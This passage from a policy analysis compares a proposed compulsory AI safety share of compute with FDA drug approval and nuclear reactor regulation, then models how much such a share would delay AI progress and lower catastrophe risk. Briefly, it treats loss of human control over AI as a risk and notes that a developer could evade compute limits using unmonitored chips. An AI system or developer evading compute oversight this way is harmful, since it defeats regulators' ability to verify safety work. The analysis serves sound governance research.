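The 11 late failures are a poor measure of the agency's influence, because a company that expects a refusal can stop before it applies. Many of the 1,146 drugs that companies dropped during trials were probably useless or harmful, and no sensible company would have sold them under any law. Others might have reached patients under a looser standard, but the totals do not show how many.

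The odds of success got worse after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues cite estimates that about one in three drugs entering human trials reached the market in the 1950s, compared with fewer than one in ten by the 1970s. Revenue from successful drugs has to cover the cost of the failures, so a lower success rate makes each success more expensive even if the cost of each trial stays the same. If testing each candidate cost $10 million, the testing cost per successful drug would rise from $30 million to more than $100 million.

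A safety share removes this risk, because a developer could still sell a model after a bad test result. An auditor might decide that some of the developer's work does not count as safety research, and the developer might pay a fine, but the model could stay on sale. This makes a safety share cheaper for developers than approval regulation, but it also gives the public less protection from a dangerous model.

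### Paying for required trials

Both rules make companies spend money on safety. For drugs, the cost of approval is what companies spend on extra testing because the agency demands it. That is less than the full $1.395 billion, which includes laboratory discovery and trials that companies would have run anyway. A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly argued in the 1970s that firms would have adopted many of the newer toxicity tests without any law, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

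How much a drug company spends on trials depends on how much evidence the FDA requires. A compulsory safety share instead sets an AI developer's spending by its size, without specifying what evidence the money will produce. Drug companies could also respond to higher costs by raising their budgets. American drug research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. An AI developer can buy more chips too, but in the meantime a safety share can slow capability research directly by diverting chips and skilled staff.

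None of the drug studies isolates this kind of diversion. After 1962, companies paid for more trials, waited longer and ran a greater risk of refusal, so the fall in new drugs reflects all of these changes. To measure diversion alone, economists would need a law that made drug companies spend, say, a quarter of their research budgets on safety but let them sell drugs without approval. Grabowski and colleagues' estimate that regulation multiplied the cost of a drug by 1.8 to 2.3 doesn't isolate diversion either, because it covers the whole approval system, and a safety share would leave out most of that system.

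### Fixed costs and small firms

Some costs of approval, such as trials, are about the same however well a drug sells. This gives companies good reason to prefer common diseases to rare ones, and Peltzman found signs that it pushed them towards bigger markets. Before 1962, the average market segment that an important new drug entered made up 1.82 percent of all prescriptions, compared with 3.49 percent afterwards.

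Medical devices provide better evidence, because the FDA has loosened the rules for some types while leaving others alone. It sorts devices into three classes, and those in Class III, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence. A Class II device usually only has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for most Class I devices the company only has to register its facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

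Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of medical device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II. Before the change, innovation in these types followed much the same path as in similar types that the FDA had not moved. Afterwards, patent filings rose by at least 140 percent relative to the comparison groups, and other inventors cited the new patents more often. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 percent, though from a base of only about one company per device type every ten years. Small firms with little experience of regulation increased their innovation the most.

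Lighter rules had less effect where the burden was already moderate. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers' preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32 percent.

Serious injuries did not rise significantly after devices moved to Class II, and they fell after devices moved to Class I. Rogers attributes part of the improvement to lawsuits, because companies lost a legal defence when their devices no longer needed FDA clearance. Injuries fell most for devices made by large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small firms can. This evidence is stronger than the studies of the 1962 law, but it concerns established devices that were relatively safe for their class. It is a weak guide to the effects of removing review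 from a new technology whose dangers nobody yet understands.

Approval takes about 34 percent longer for a new kind of device than for the first similar device to follow, according to research by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School described in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay costs the pioneer about 7 percent of its expected revenue over the product's life and makes small companies less likely to go first. Supporters of approval argue that it can also help new firms, because customers are more willing to buy from an unknown company when an agency has checked its product. Rogers' results suggest that the burden of approval outweighed any such advantage for the devices that moved to Class II.

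A safety share would affect small firms differently from an approval process with a fixed cost. Suppose one developer has a research budget of $100 million and another has $10 billion. An approval process costing $75 million would take three-quarters of the smaller budget and less than 1 percent of the larger one. A 25 percent share would cost the small developer $25 million and the large one $2.5 billion, so the small developer would pay less than for approval and the large one far more.

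### The case against an FDA for AI

Critics expect approval regulation to do even more damage in AI than in medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay responding to Hassett's comparison of AI models with drugs, gives the example of beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for harmful drugs they approve but rarely notices the patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved.

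The essay argues that delaying a general-purpose AI model could do wider harm than delaying a drug, since people might use the same model to diagnose diseases, find security flaws and speed up research. Unlike large companies, start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not afford lawyers or survive a long wait. The essay also argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring approval before release might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone can hear it.

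The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. This makes the agency look slower than it is, because the drug figure includes all the laboratory work and trials from discovery onward. It is fairer to use the 14 months that drug approvals took in 2002, though even that would use up most or all of a typical model's useful life.

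Most of these objections apply only to a gate. Under a safety share, no official would decide whether to release a particular model, so nobody would have a reason to delay one out of fear of blame. The share could still postpone benefits if it slowed the research behind later models.

The objection about large companies partly applies. Every developer would have to keep records and pay for audits, and these costs would not fall in proportion to a developer's size. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as long as companies could not avoid the rule by splitting up.

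A small developer might also have to give up more of its capability research. The company in Gan's reference case could meet a 25 percent safety requirement using only chips that had been serving customers. But a start-up that used 90 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 5 percent for customers would have to cut capability research to 75 percent, even if it stopped serving customers.

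## How much of the nuclear slowdown came from having to build reactors?

Getting a drug approved mainly takes time and money for trials. A company building a reactor must also borrow billions of dollars for a plant that earns nothing until it opens. New safety rules did some of their worst damage to American nuclear power when they took effect while plants were half built. AI models never go through a comparable stage, so the nuclear record can mislead anyone who does not separate the cost of the rules from the cost of construction.

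### New rules for a half-built plant

Under the older licensing procedure, companies completed their designs during construction, so the NRC had years to impose new requirements, and it often did in the 1970s and 1980s. In the worst cases, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, companies had to redo extensive work mid-construction to meet higher standards. Some of the new rules responded to accidents, such as a 1975 fire in a cable room at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

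When a requirement changes, engineers have to revise the drawings, and workers may have to tear out and replace finished concrete, pipes or cables while other crews wait. During the delay, the company owes interest on what it has already spent and has no electricity from the plant to sell.

Suppose a plant costs $6 billion, and the company borrows $1 billion at the start of each of six years and repays nothing until the plant opens. At 8 percent interest, it owes $7.9 billion on opening day. The table shows how much interest a two-year delay adds, assuming the company spends nothing while work is stopped.

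| When the delay comes | Extra interest at 4 percent | Extra interest at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction starts | None | None |
| Halfway through construction | $0.30 billion | $0.73 billion |
| After the plant is finished | $0.56 billion | $1.32 billion |

If a new rule caused the delay halfway through construction and also forced $500 million of rework when building resumed, the debt at 8 percent interest would reach $9.3 billion, 17 percent more than planned. The same rule would have cost much less if it had taken effect before construction began.

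An unfinished plant can tie up a great deal of money, whatever the reason for stopping. In the early 1980s, the cover of a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) showed a reactor in Washington State that its owners had deferred indefinitely. The reactor was 60 percent complete and had already cost $2.1 billion.

### Costs in other countries

If safety rules inevitably made reactors more expensive, costs should have risen wherever governments regulated them. Until 2016, almost all the evidence came from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covered more countries. According to a summary of the same name by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three worked, the data include 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors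 built worldwide.

They compared overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if a company built it in one night and paid no interest. Costs rose unusually steeply in the United States and more slowly in many other countries. In South Korea they fell continuously. Korea began by importing large foreign reactors instead of developing its own, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants. The Breakthrough Institute lists stable regulation, standard designs and building several reactors on one site among the things that appear to keep costs down.

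In the same journal, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that leaving out interest hides one of the main costs of slow construction. They also argue that the French figure of €73 billion for the whole programme is far too low, and that the total is €106 billion with all engineering and interest included. They attribute part of the early fall in American costs to small demonstration reactors that had little in common with later plants. They say that from the 1970s onwards overnight costs fell only in South Korea, where the figures came from the utility itself and were not independently audited.

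Both groups had a stake in the argument. The Breakthrough Institute had already published a report on making nuclear power cheap, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler had written the earlier studies that the new paper was meant to correct. The critics are right that costs rose in most countries, but their objection about interest probably does little to weaken the Korean case. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that South Korea, China and Japan have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, and a shorter build means less interest. The missing audit is a more serious problem, so the Korean figures are encouraging but uncertain evidence that a country can regulate reactors and still build them more cheaply over time.

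The two sides agree that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania raised American costs. Spending and building times rose sharply for plants then under construction, as one would expect if new rules did the most harm to half-built plants. Even so, the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build. Koomey and colleagues add that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. The rules that followed it cannot explain those cancellations, although regulation had already been tightening earlier in the decade.

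### Safety rules and wasted labour

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that across 107 US nuclear plants, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs that companies had built most, although engineers usually expect later plants of the same design to cost less.

Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase in construction costs for one common Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987, even though the reactor itself had not changed. The federal database that supplied the figures listed many causes, including the rapid growth of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections and low morale among workers. Regulation contributed to most of these, but the database did not include the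 cost of each one.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, another 30 percent to research and development, and most of the rest to workers getting less done for other reasons.

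The 30 percent estimate for safety rules covers only the direct cost of one building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it does not show how much those rules raised the cost of nuclear power overall. It leaves out indirect costs, which would include much of the expense of reviews and paperwork. Some of the research and development also had safety aims. For example, a newer design could cool itself with less help from operators, but it needed a steel shell five times as thick.

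From 1976 to 1987, the amount of steel that workers building reactor containments installed per hour fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete fell by half. In a survey from the period, skilled workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, got in each other's way or had clashing schedules. More recently, crews at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. Vogtle's two new reactors, which joined the grid in 2023 and 2024, were the most expensive in American history, according to *Financing the Nuclear Future*.

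Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the cost overrun of a whole plant. They compared two benchmark reactors from 1987. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest at 4 percent, the gap was $1.31 billion. In their model, rework caused 48 percent of the gap, low productivity 30 percent, interest 18 percent and late supplies 4 percent.

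Forsyth and colleagues attribute 41 percent of the extra cost to designers and managers, 26 percent to construction subcontractors, 22 percent to the regulator and 11 percent to equipment suppliers. These shares depend heavily on assumptions. They blame the regulator for all rework caused by starting with an unfinished design, which accounts for about 17 of its 22 percentage points, but a company might start too early for its own reasons. They also acknowledge that their 4 percent interest rate is very low for the 1980s. A higher rate would make interest a larger part of the total.

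This evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for the regulator's share of the American slowdown. The two attempted breakdowns suggest that the share was substantial but less than half, and the larger of them omits costs that would probably raise it. It is much clearer how the damage happened. In the model of the whole plant, the entire overrun, including the regulator's part, came from redoing work, working slowly, waiting for supplies or paying interest on a construction project.

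### A faster nuclear regulator

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC to speed up licensing. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. It also required the agency to propose revised rules by February 2026 and finalize them by November 2026.

The order called for the NRC to reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection: the assumption that even a small dose carries a proportionate risk, and the requirement that operators keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, object that neither has a well-tested replacement and that the reforms make the regulator less independent. They attribute much of the pressure for speed to AI companies, which want more electricity for their data centres.

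A faster permit decision may save less than its supporters hope. Guerra and Khlaaf put the development of a nuclear plant at 10 to 20 years, and a shorter review would not shorten much of that time. Waiting for a permit also adds little interest if the company has not yet borrowed much. Stable rules during construction would probably save more. Rewriting the whole rulebook might once have caused a lot of rework, but *Financing the Nuclear Future* counted no conventional reactors under construction in the United States, compared with more than 60 worldwide.

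### What is left when the product is software

If a regulator changes its requirements when an AI developer is halfway through training a model, the developer can save the partly trained model and use the chips for other work, such as serving customers. The owner of a half-built reactor has no such alternative. Finished models are also easier to change than finished reactors. A developer can alter a model once and copy the new version to all its servers, while an electricity company has to refit its reactors one by one.

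Changing a model can still be expensive. A developer might have to repeat a long training run, and it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. It could also lose sales or its lead over a competitor during a delay, and those losses might exceed the interest on a reactor. But its chips can earn money in the meantime, so its debt need not grow as it does for an idle plant.

Developers may even recover some of the lost time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a proposed US-China agreement to pause progress in AI software while both countries keep adding computing power. If the agreement broke down, researchers would have far more chips than before, and progress could be much faster. The paper presents this as a danger, but it also means that a two-year software pause might delay AI by less than two years. The pause would then sacrifice less innovation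 and add less safety than its length suggests.

A safety share does not require a pause. If lawmakers raised the share from 10 to 25 percent, a developer would have to reassign chips and people but would not have to undo finished work.

### Data centres as a control point

AI also has a construction stage, because models run in data centres that need buildings, chips and power. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope to get another 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028, though a large reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt. Other power sources may fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem* argues that power shortages probably won't hold back American data centres dramatically or permanently.

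A government could regulate large data centres much as it regulates reactors. They are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track software. Their owners would also face the kind of financial risk that reactor builders face. If officials changed the cooling or security requirements when a data centre was half built, its owner would have to redo work and pay interest while the building sat unused.

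A limit on data centres would not by itself raise the share of chips used for safety research, because the same chips can serve any purpose. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 5 percent of them for safety research. If a new rule limited it to 80,000 chips and it kept the same proportions, capability and safety research would both shrink by a fifth, with safety research falling from 5,000 chips to 4,000.

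Larsen and Dean show how their hypothetical company could change its priorities without building or closing anything. Capability research would fall from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, while research with minimal capability effects would rise from 4 to 11 percent and customers' share would rise from 19 to 51 percent.

Officials could attach a safety share to a data centre's permit, but they would still need to know what its chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research, short of switching off the chips, depends on records of how they are used. Without such records, a developer could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

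### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

People still make the comparison despite these differences. In October 2026, OpenAI's former safety lead called for frontier model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this research is about weapons and diplomacy, so it has little to do with the cost of a power station. Several proposals, for example, treat advanced chips as an input that governments can restrict, like the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

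Critics reply that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, and depends more on private companies. Experts also disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but thinks the analogy can still give researchers cautionary examples of failed policies and concepts for describing rivalry between states. It can also make ambitious ideas seem worth discussing.

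One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason, even though chips are very different from uranium. Copying a specific nuclear policy to AI is harder to justify, because the two fields would have to be much more alike.

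### The reactor argument for 25 percent

ptd's proposal copies a number. The post argues that nuclear plants often put at least 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs into safety protocols and procedures, and takes the midpoint as a target for AI compute.

The evidence for that range is thin. ptd links to an entry in the US Department of Energy's library of technical reports and to a European summary of answers from companies that design small modular reactors, and singles out Hitachi's answer. ptd quotes neither source and does not explain what safety includes in either. A vendor's answer about its own small reactor would still be weak evidence of what large plants have spent.

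It is hard to give a single correct figure for how much of a reactor's cost goes to safety, because some parts serve other purposes too. The containment building keeps radioactive material in and protects the reactor from a crashing aircraft, but it also helps support the equipment that makes steam, so the figure depends on how much of the building's cost is counted as safety.

The comparison also mixes up spending on safeguards for a particular system with spending on safety research. A reactor's capital budget pays for physical protection at one plant, including thick walls and backup equipment. In AI, the closest equivalents are the safeguards around a model in use, such as secure servers and misuse classifiers. ptd's figure could at most support spending a quarter of an AI system's cost on such safeguards. It is little guide to how much a developer should spend on research into making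 future models safe.

ptd's deadline, a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, involves another nuclear comparison. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd then assumes that the danger doubles with every five points. On those figures, AI would reach the scale of Chernobyl after about seven or eight doublings, at a score between 203 and 208.

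ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The five-point rule comes from an older relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The calculation also treats one theft and one nuclear accident as measures of how dangerous whole technologies are.

Even with a better estimate of what reactors spend, the two rules would differ in a basic way. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand certain accidents, whatever the cost, rather than requiring the company to spend a quarter of its budget on safety. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of safety equipment and $4 billion of everything else, so safety is 20 percent of the total. If engineers can provide the same protection for $500 million, the safety share falls to 11 percent and the public is just as safe. Under a rule requiring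 20 percent, the company would have to spend another $500 million on safety, whether or not it was useful.

The share of spending that goes to safety can also rise without making anyone safer. The containment building, which could be counted as safety spending, cost more in 1987 than in 1976 even though its design stayed the same. The main reason was that workers installed steel and concrete more slowly. An AI developer could also reach 25 percent by running its safety experiments inefficiently.

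Other proposals for a 25 percent share for safety, such as Lifland and colleagues', do not rely on the comparison with reactors. A fixed budget may also be easier to defend while nobody can write the AI equivalent of a containment standard. Gan tested rules that keep the share constant and found that committing to such a rule before knowing how well safety research would work did little harm, unless the research also made models more capable.

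## How much would a safety share slow AI research?

The delay depends mainly on how much of the extra safety compute is taken from capability research, since taking compute from customers does not postpone new capabilities. No government has imposed a safety share, so nobody has data on its effects comparable to the data on drug and reactor regulation. The closest substitute is Gan's mathematical model of a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

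### Pace, compute and capability

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, during which AI speeds up AI research itself. The period starts when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. At any moment, the pace of capability research is:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is the developer's total compute, and x is the fraction that goes to capability research, so that research uses x × K of compute. φ(F) is a productivity term that rises with F, because better models make researchers faster. The exponent ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the pace responds to extra compute.

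In the baseline, ε is 1/2, so a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Total compute doubles every six months, and φ(F) rises tenfold over the period. If the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers, it reaches the endpoint in 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from Lifland and colleagues' worked example, while the exponent and the three shares are Gan's assumptions.

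The safety share does not appear in the equation, so it changes the pace only if it changes x. If the developer raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of compute by taking compute from customers, x would stay at 50 percent. If it left customers' compute unchanged, x would fall to 30 percent.

### Working out the delay

The delay from a cut to 30 percent follows from Gan's equation, although Gan does not work through this case. Research capacity, (x × K)^ε, is how much research the developer can do at a given moment. Raising capability from 0 to 1 requires the same total capacity, added up over time, however long the developer takes, because φ(F) depends on the capability reached and not on the date.

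1. Cutting capability research from 50 to 30 percent of compute multiplies the pace, at any given date and capability, by √(30/50) = √0.6, or about 0.77.
2. Total compute doubles every six months and ε is 1/2, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. By month *t*, a full-speed developer has accumulated an amount proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At month 18, this is about 1.83.
3. The slowed developer accumulates only 0.77 times as much by any date. It therefore finishes in month *T*, where 0.77 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83.
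4. This gives 2^(*T*/12) = 3.36, so *T* is about 21 months.

The delay is three months. Without compute growth, the same cut would have extended the 18 months to more than 23. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer has more chips by the later stages.

A three-month delay can still leave a large gap in capability. In Gan's baseline, progress accelerates so much that a full-speed developer covers the second half of the scale in the last three months. When it finishes in month 18, the slowed developer has only just passed the halfway point.

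The table applies the same method to several rules. It assumes that a developer would apply Bengio and colleagues' one-third share to its research compute without changing the total, and that capability research would get all the compute left over by Lifland and colleagues' two floors. In Larsen and Dean's example, the starting figure of 66 percent includes 2 percent of compute that serves customers but also feeds training. The last column gives the longest delay that each cut could cause to any milestone if compute kept growing at the same rate.

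| Rule | Capability research, before and after | Delay at the endpoint | Limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent for safety, taken from customers | 50% and 50% | None | None |
| One third of research compute for safety | 50% and 37% | 1.8 months | 2.7 months |
| 25 percent for safety, taken from capability research | 50% and 30% | 3.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Larsen and Dean's example of pacing | 66% and 20% | 7.3 months | 10.3 months |
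| 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety | 50% and 5% | 15.1 months | 19.9 months |

### Why the delay has a limit

Suppose a rule cuts the research share once, from x_old to x_new, and total compute keeps growing at a steady rate G. The slowed developer then always has as much research compute as a full-speed developer had *d* months earlier, where:

d = ln(x_old / x_new) / G

When compute doubles every six months, G is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 a month. For a cut from 50 to 30 percent, *d* is ln(5/3) / 0.116, or about 4.4 months.

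The delay is at most 4.4 months. A developer that did no capability research for the first 4.4 months and then devoted 30 percent of its compute to it would, from then on, have exactly the research compute that a full-speed developer had 4.4 months earlier. It would therefore reach every milestone exactly 4.4 months late. A developer that devotes 30 percent from the first day also makes some progress during those early months, so its delay is always shorter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same relationship, called the replay identity, to work out how a developer that starts late can repeat the full-speed path with a smaller share of its chips.

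The limit does not depend on ε or φ(F), but ε affects how much of the delay appears within the period. If Gan's baseline still took 18 months at full speed, a cut to 30 percent would delay the endpoint by 2.1 months with ε at 0.3 and by 4 months with ε at 1.

Long delays require very deep cuts to capability research, because the maximum delay grows only with the logarithm of the cut. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that stretching the period from 18 to 69 months would require cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of compute.

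The delay from an approval gate has no comparable limit if research has to stop for each review. Suppose a developer climbs Gan's capability scale in ten equal steps, building a new model at each, and must stop capability research for a month after each of the first nine. The same method gives a delay of 7.4 months in reaching the endpoint. With 20 smaller steps and 19 reviews, the delay is 15.8 months. Growing compute shortens the work between reviews but not the reviews, so the total delay keeps rising with the number of models. A developer that could continue its research during a review would lose much less time.

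The delay from a rule based on evidence also depends on how well safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan compares fixed compute shares with a ceiling on monthly risk, under which the developer slows down whenever the danger gets too high. Gan sets both rules to cause a 12-month delay in the baseline. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the ceiling causes a 25-month delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. The compute shares still cause a 12-month delay, but the public faces more danger. A safety share therefore makes the delay easier to predict than the benefit to safety.

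### What could change the delay

The limit depends on compute continuing to grow. Doubling every six months is a fast case. Gan compares it with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which quadrupled from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. But Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and spending doesn't directly measure chips. If compute doubled only once a year, a cut from 50 to 30 percent would delay the endpoint by 3.9 months, and the limit would double to 8.8 months.

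A safety share could also slow the growth of compute. Suppose a developer kept 50 percent of its compute in capability research, but its total compute doubled every seven months instead of six. It would reach the endpoint a month late, and the delay would then keep growing without limit.

Gan assumes that the rule does not affect how many chips a developer buys. This is reasonable at first, because developers sign contracts for compute years in advance. Later, the rule could reduce or increase purchases. A developer that had diverted chips from serving customers would have less revenue to buy new ones. One that had cut research from 50 to 30 percent of its compute could restore its old pace of research by buying two-thirds more compute, if it could find and afford enough chips.

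A safety share that rises over time also causes a longer delay. ptd's proposal, for example, would require more than 25 percent as models improved further. If the rule always leaves some minimum share of compute for capability research, the delay still has a limit, which the formula gives with that minimum as the new share. A 10 percent minimum would limit the delay to 13.9 months. If the rule instead halved the capability research share every six months, it would cancel out the growth in compute, and the developer would fall behind without limit.

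Safety work that also makes models more capable reduces the delay. Gan accounts for this by counting every five chips used for safety as one chip used for capability research. On that assumption, taking a 25 percent share from capability research delays the endpoint by 2.2 months instead of 3. If the developer takes the chips from customers, the endpoint arrives almost two weeks early. A safety share could then speed up frontier AI development even if the developer classified all its work honestly.

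This overlap also makes it harder to choose the right share in advance. Gan tests 13 versions of safety research. If safety work has no effect on capability, a fixed rule adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with a rule chosen with full knowledge. If it does, the fixed rule can add 5.9 points, even with a modest limit on what customers lose. When safety work speeds up capability research, customers get better models sooner and lose less, so an informed regulator would have demanded more safety compute. Larsen and Dean's stricter definition of safety work would avoid this problem, but auditors would still have to recognise work that advances both safety and capability.

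### Who should give up the chips?

Under a simple safety share, the developer decides whether the chips for safety work come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan asks which source a regulator should prefer. The better source is the one that reduces the danger more for the same loss of service to customers. That service depends on both the amount of compute used to serve them and the quality of the models.

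Taking chips from customers reduces service immediately, while taking them from capability research hurts customers later by delaying better models. It may also delay the point when capability research ends and its chips become free for customers. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to each existing model for longer. After allowing for both effects, Gan finds that a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

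The comparison then depends on the share of its compute that the developer could use to serve customers after reaching the endpoint. Gan finds that the chips for safety work should be taken from those serving customers if that share is above 63.5 percent, and from capability research if it is below. The larger the share, the more service would improve at the endpoint, so the more customers lose from any delay in reaching it.

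Gan calculates the threshold for a safety share of about 14.8 percent, with all of the compute taken from customers. They would lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the takeoff period. If a 25 percent share were taken the same way, they would lose about 25 percent of that value and be left with a quarter of all compute. That is close to the point where customers have 22 percent of compute, at which Gan finds that further chips should come from capability research, however many could serve customers after the endpoint, because each additional chip matters more to customers when they have few left.

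The threshold stays between about 60 and 64 percent in Gan's tests with takeoff periods of 9, 18 and 36 months, but it depends heavily on assumptions about research and customers. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, or if ε is below 0.31, capability research should give up the chips in every case. If its starting share is below 42 percent, or if ε is above 0.85, customers should give them up even if they could not use any extra compute after the endpoint.

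The value customers place on extra service matters as much. Gan's baseline assumes that this value rises with the square root of service. If it rises with the fourth root instead, extra service is worth less, and capability research should always be profitable. Estimates of how customers respond to the price of using language models suggest that value does rise more slowly than the baseline assumes, but they cover only the short run.

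Anthropic's filing gives some idea of developers' starting positions. Gan calculates from it that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent therefore went to other uses in that half-year, above the 64 percent mark. Gan concludes that, on these figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

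That conclusion is less secure than it appears. The 73 percent includes safety research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its AI models, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent. The figure also measures money, while the model divides compute. Gan also cites estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

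A developer that uses a larger share of its compute for capability research would also be delayed less by the same safety rule. Moving 20 percentage points of compute away from that research would delay the endpoint by 1.9 months for a developer that began at 70 percent, compared with 3 months for one that began at 50 percent.

### What the extra compute buys

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety work removes about 8 percent of the danger still ahead. Half of this learning would continue without any compute set aside for safety, partly because developers learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent therefore uses five times as much compute but speeds up learning by only about 62 percent.

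Gan estimates that AI development at full speed has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Spending a constant 14.8 percent of compute on safety, taken from the compute that serves customers, reduces the probability to 58 percent. A better-timed rule that takes the same amount from customers overall reduces it to 51 percent. This rule starts with more than a third of compute on safety and falls to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Neither rule delays any capability. Letting the developer also cut capability research lowers the probability under the timed rule by less than one additional percentage point.

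In Gan's model, safety compute works best early because knowledge gained then protects against all later danger. Customers also lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. ptd's proposal instead raises the safety share as models improve. Gan's result could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough.

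The fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent is not evidence that a safety share would work in practice. The 75 percent is Lifland and colleagues' judgment, not a measurement. They also estimate that regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which assumes that safety research works fairly well. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent.

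If safety research is much less productive than assumed, a safety share barely reduces the probability of catastrophe. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the probability is 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

Slowing AI research can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan considers a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety and limits capability research to 7.7 percent, which delays the endpoint by 12 months. If the safety work is useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. Useless safety work would leave the danger unchanged if the safety share came from compute used to serve customers.

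### When developers compete

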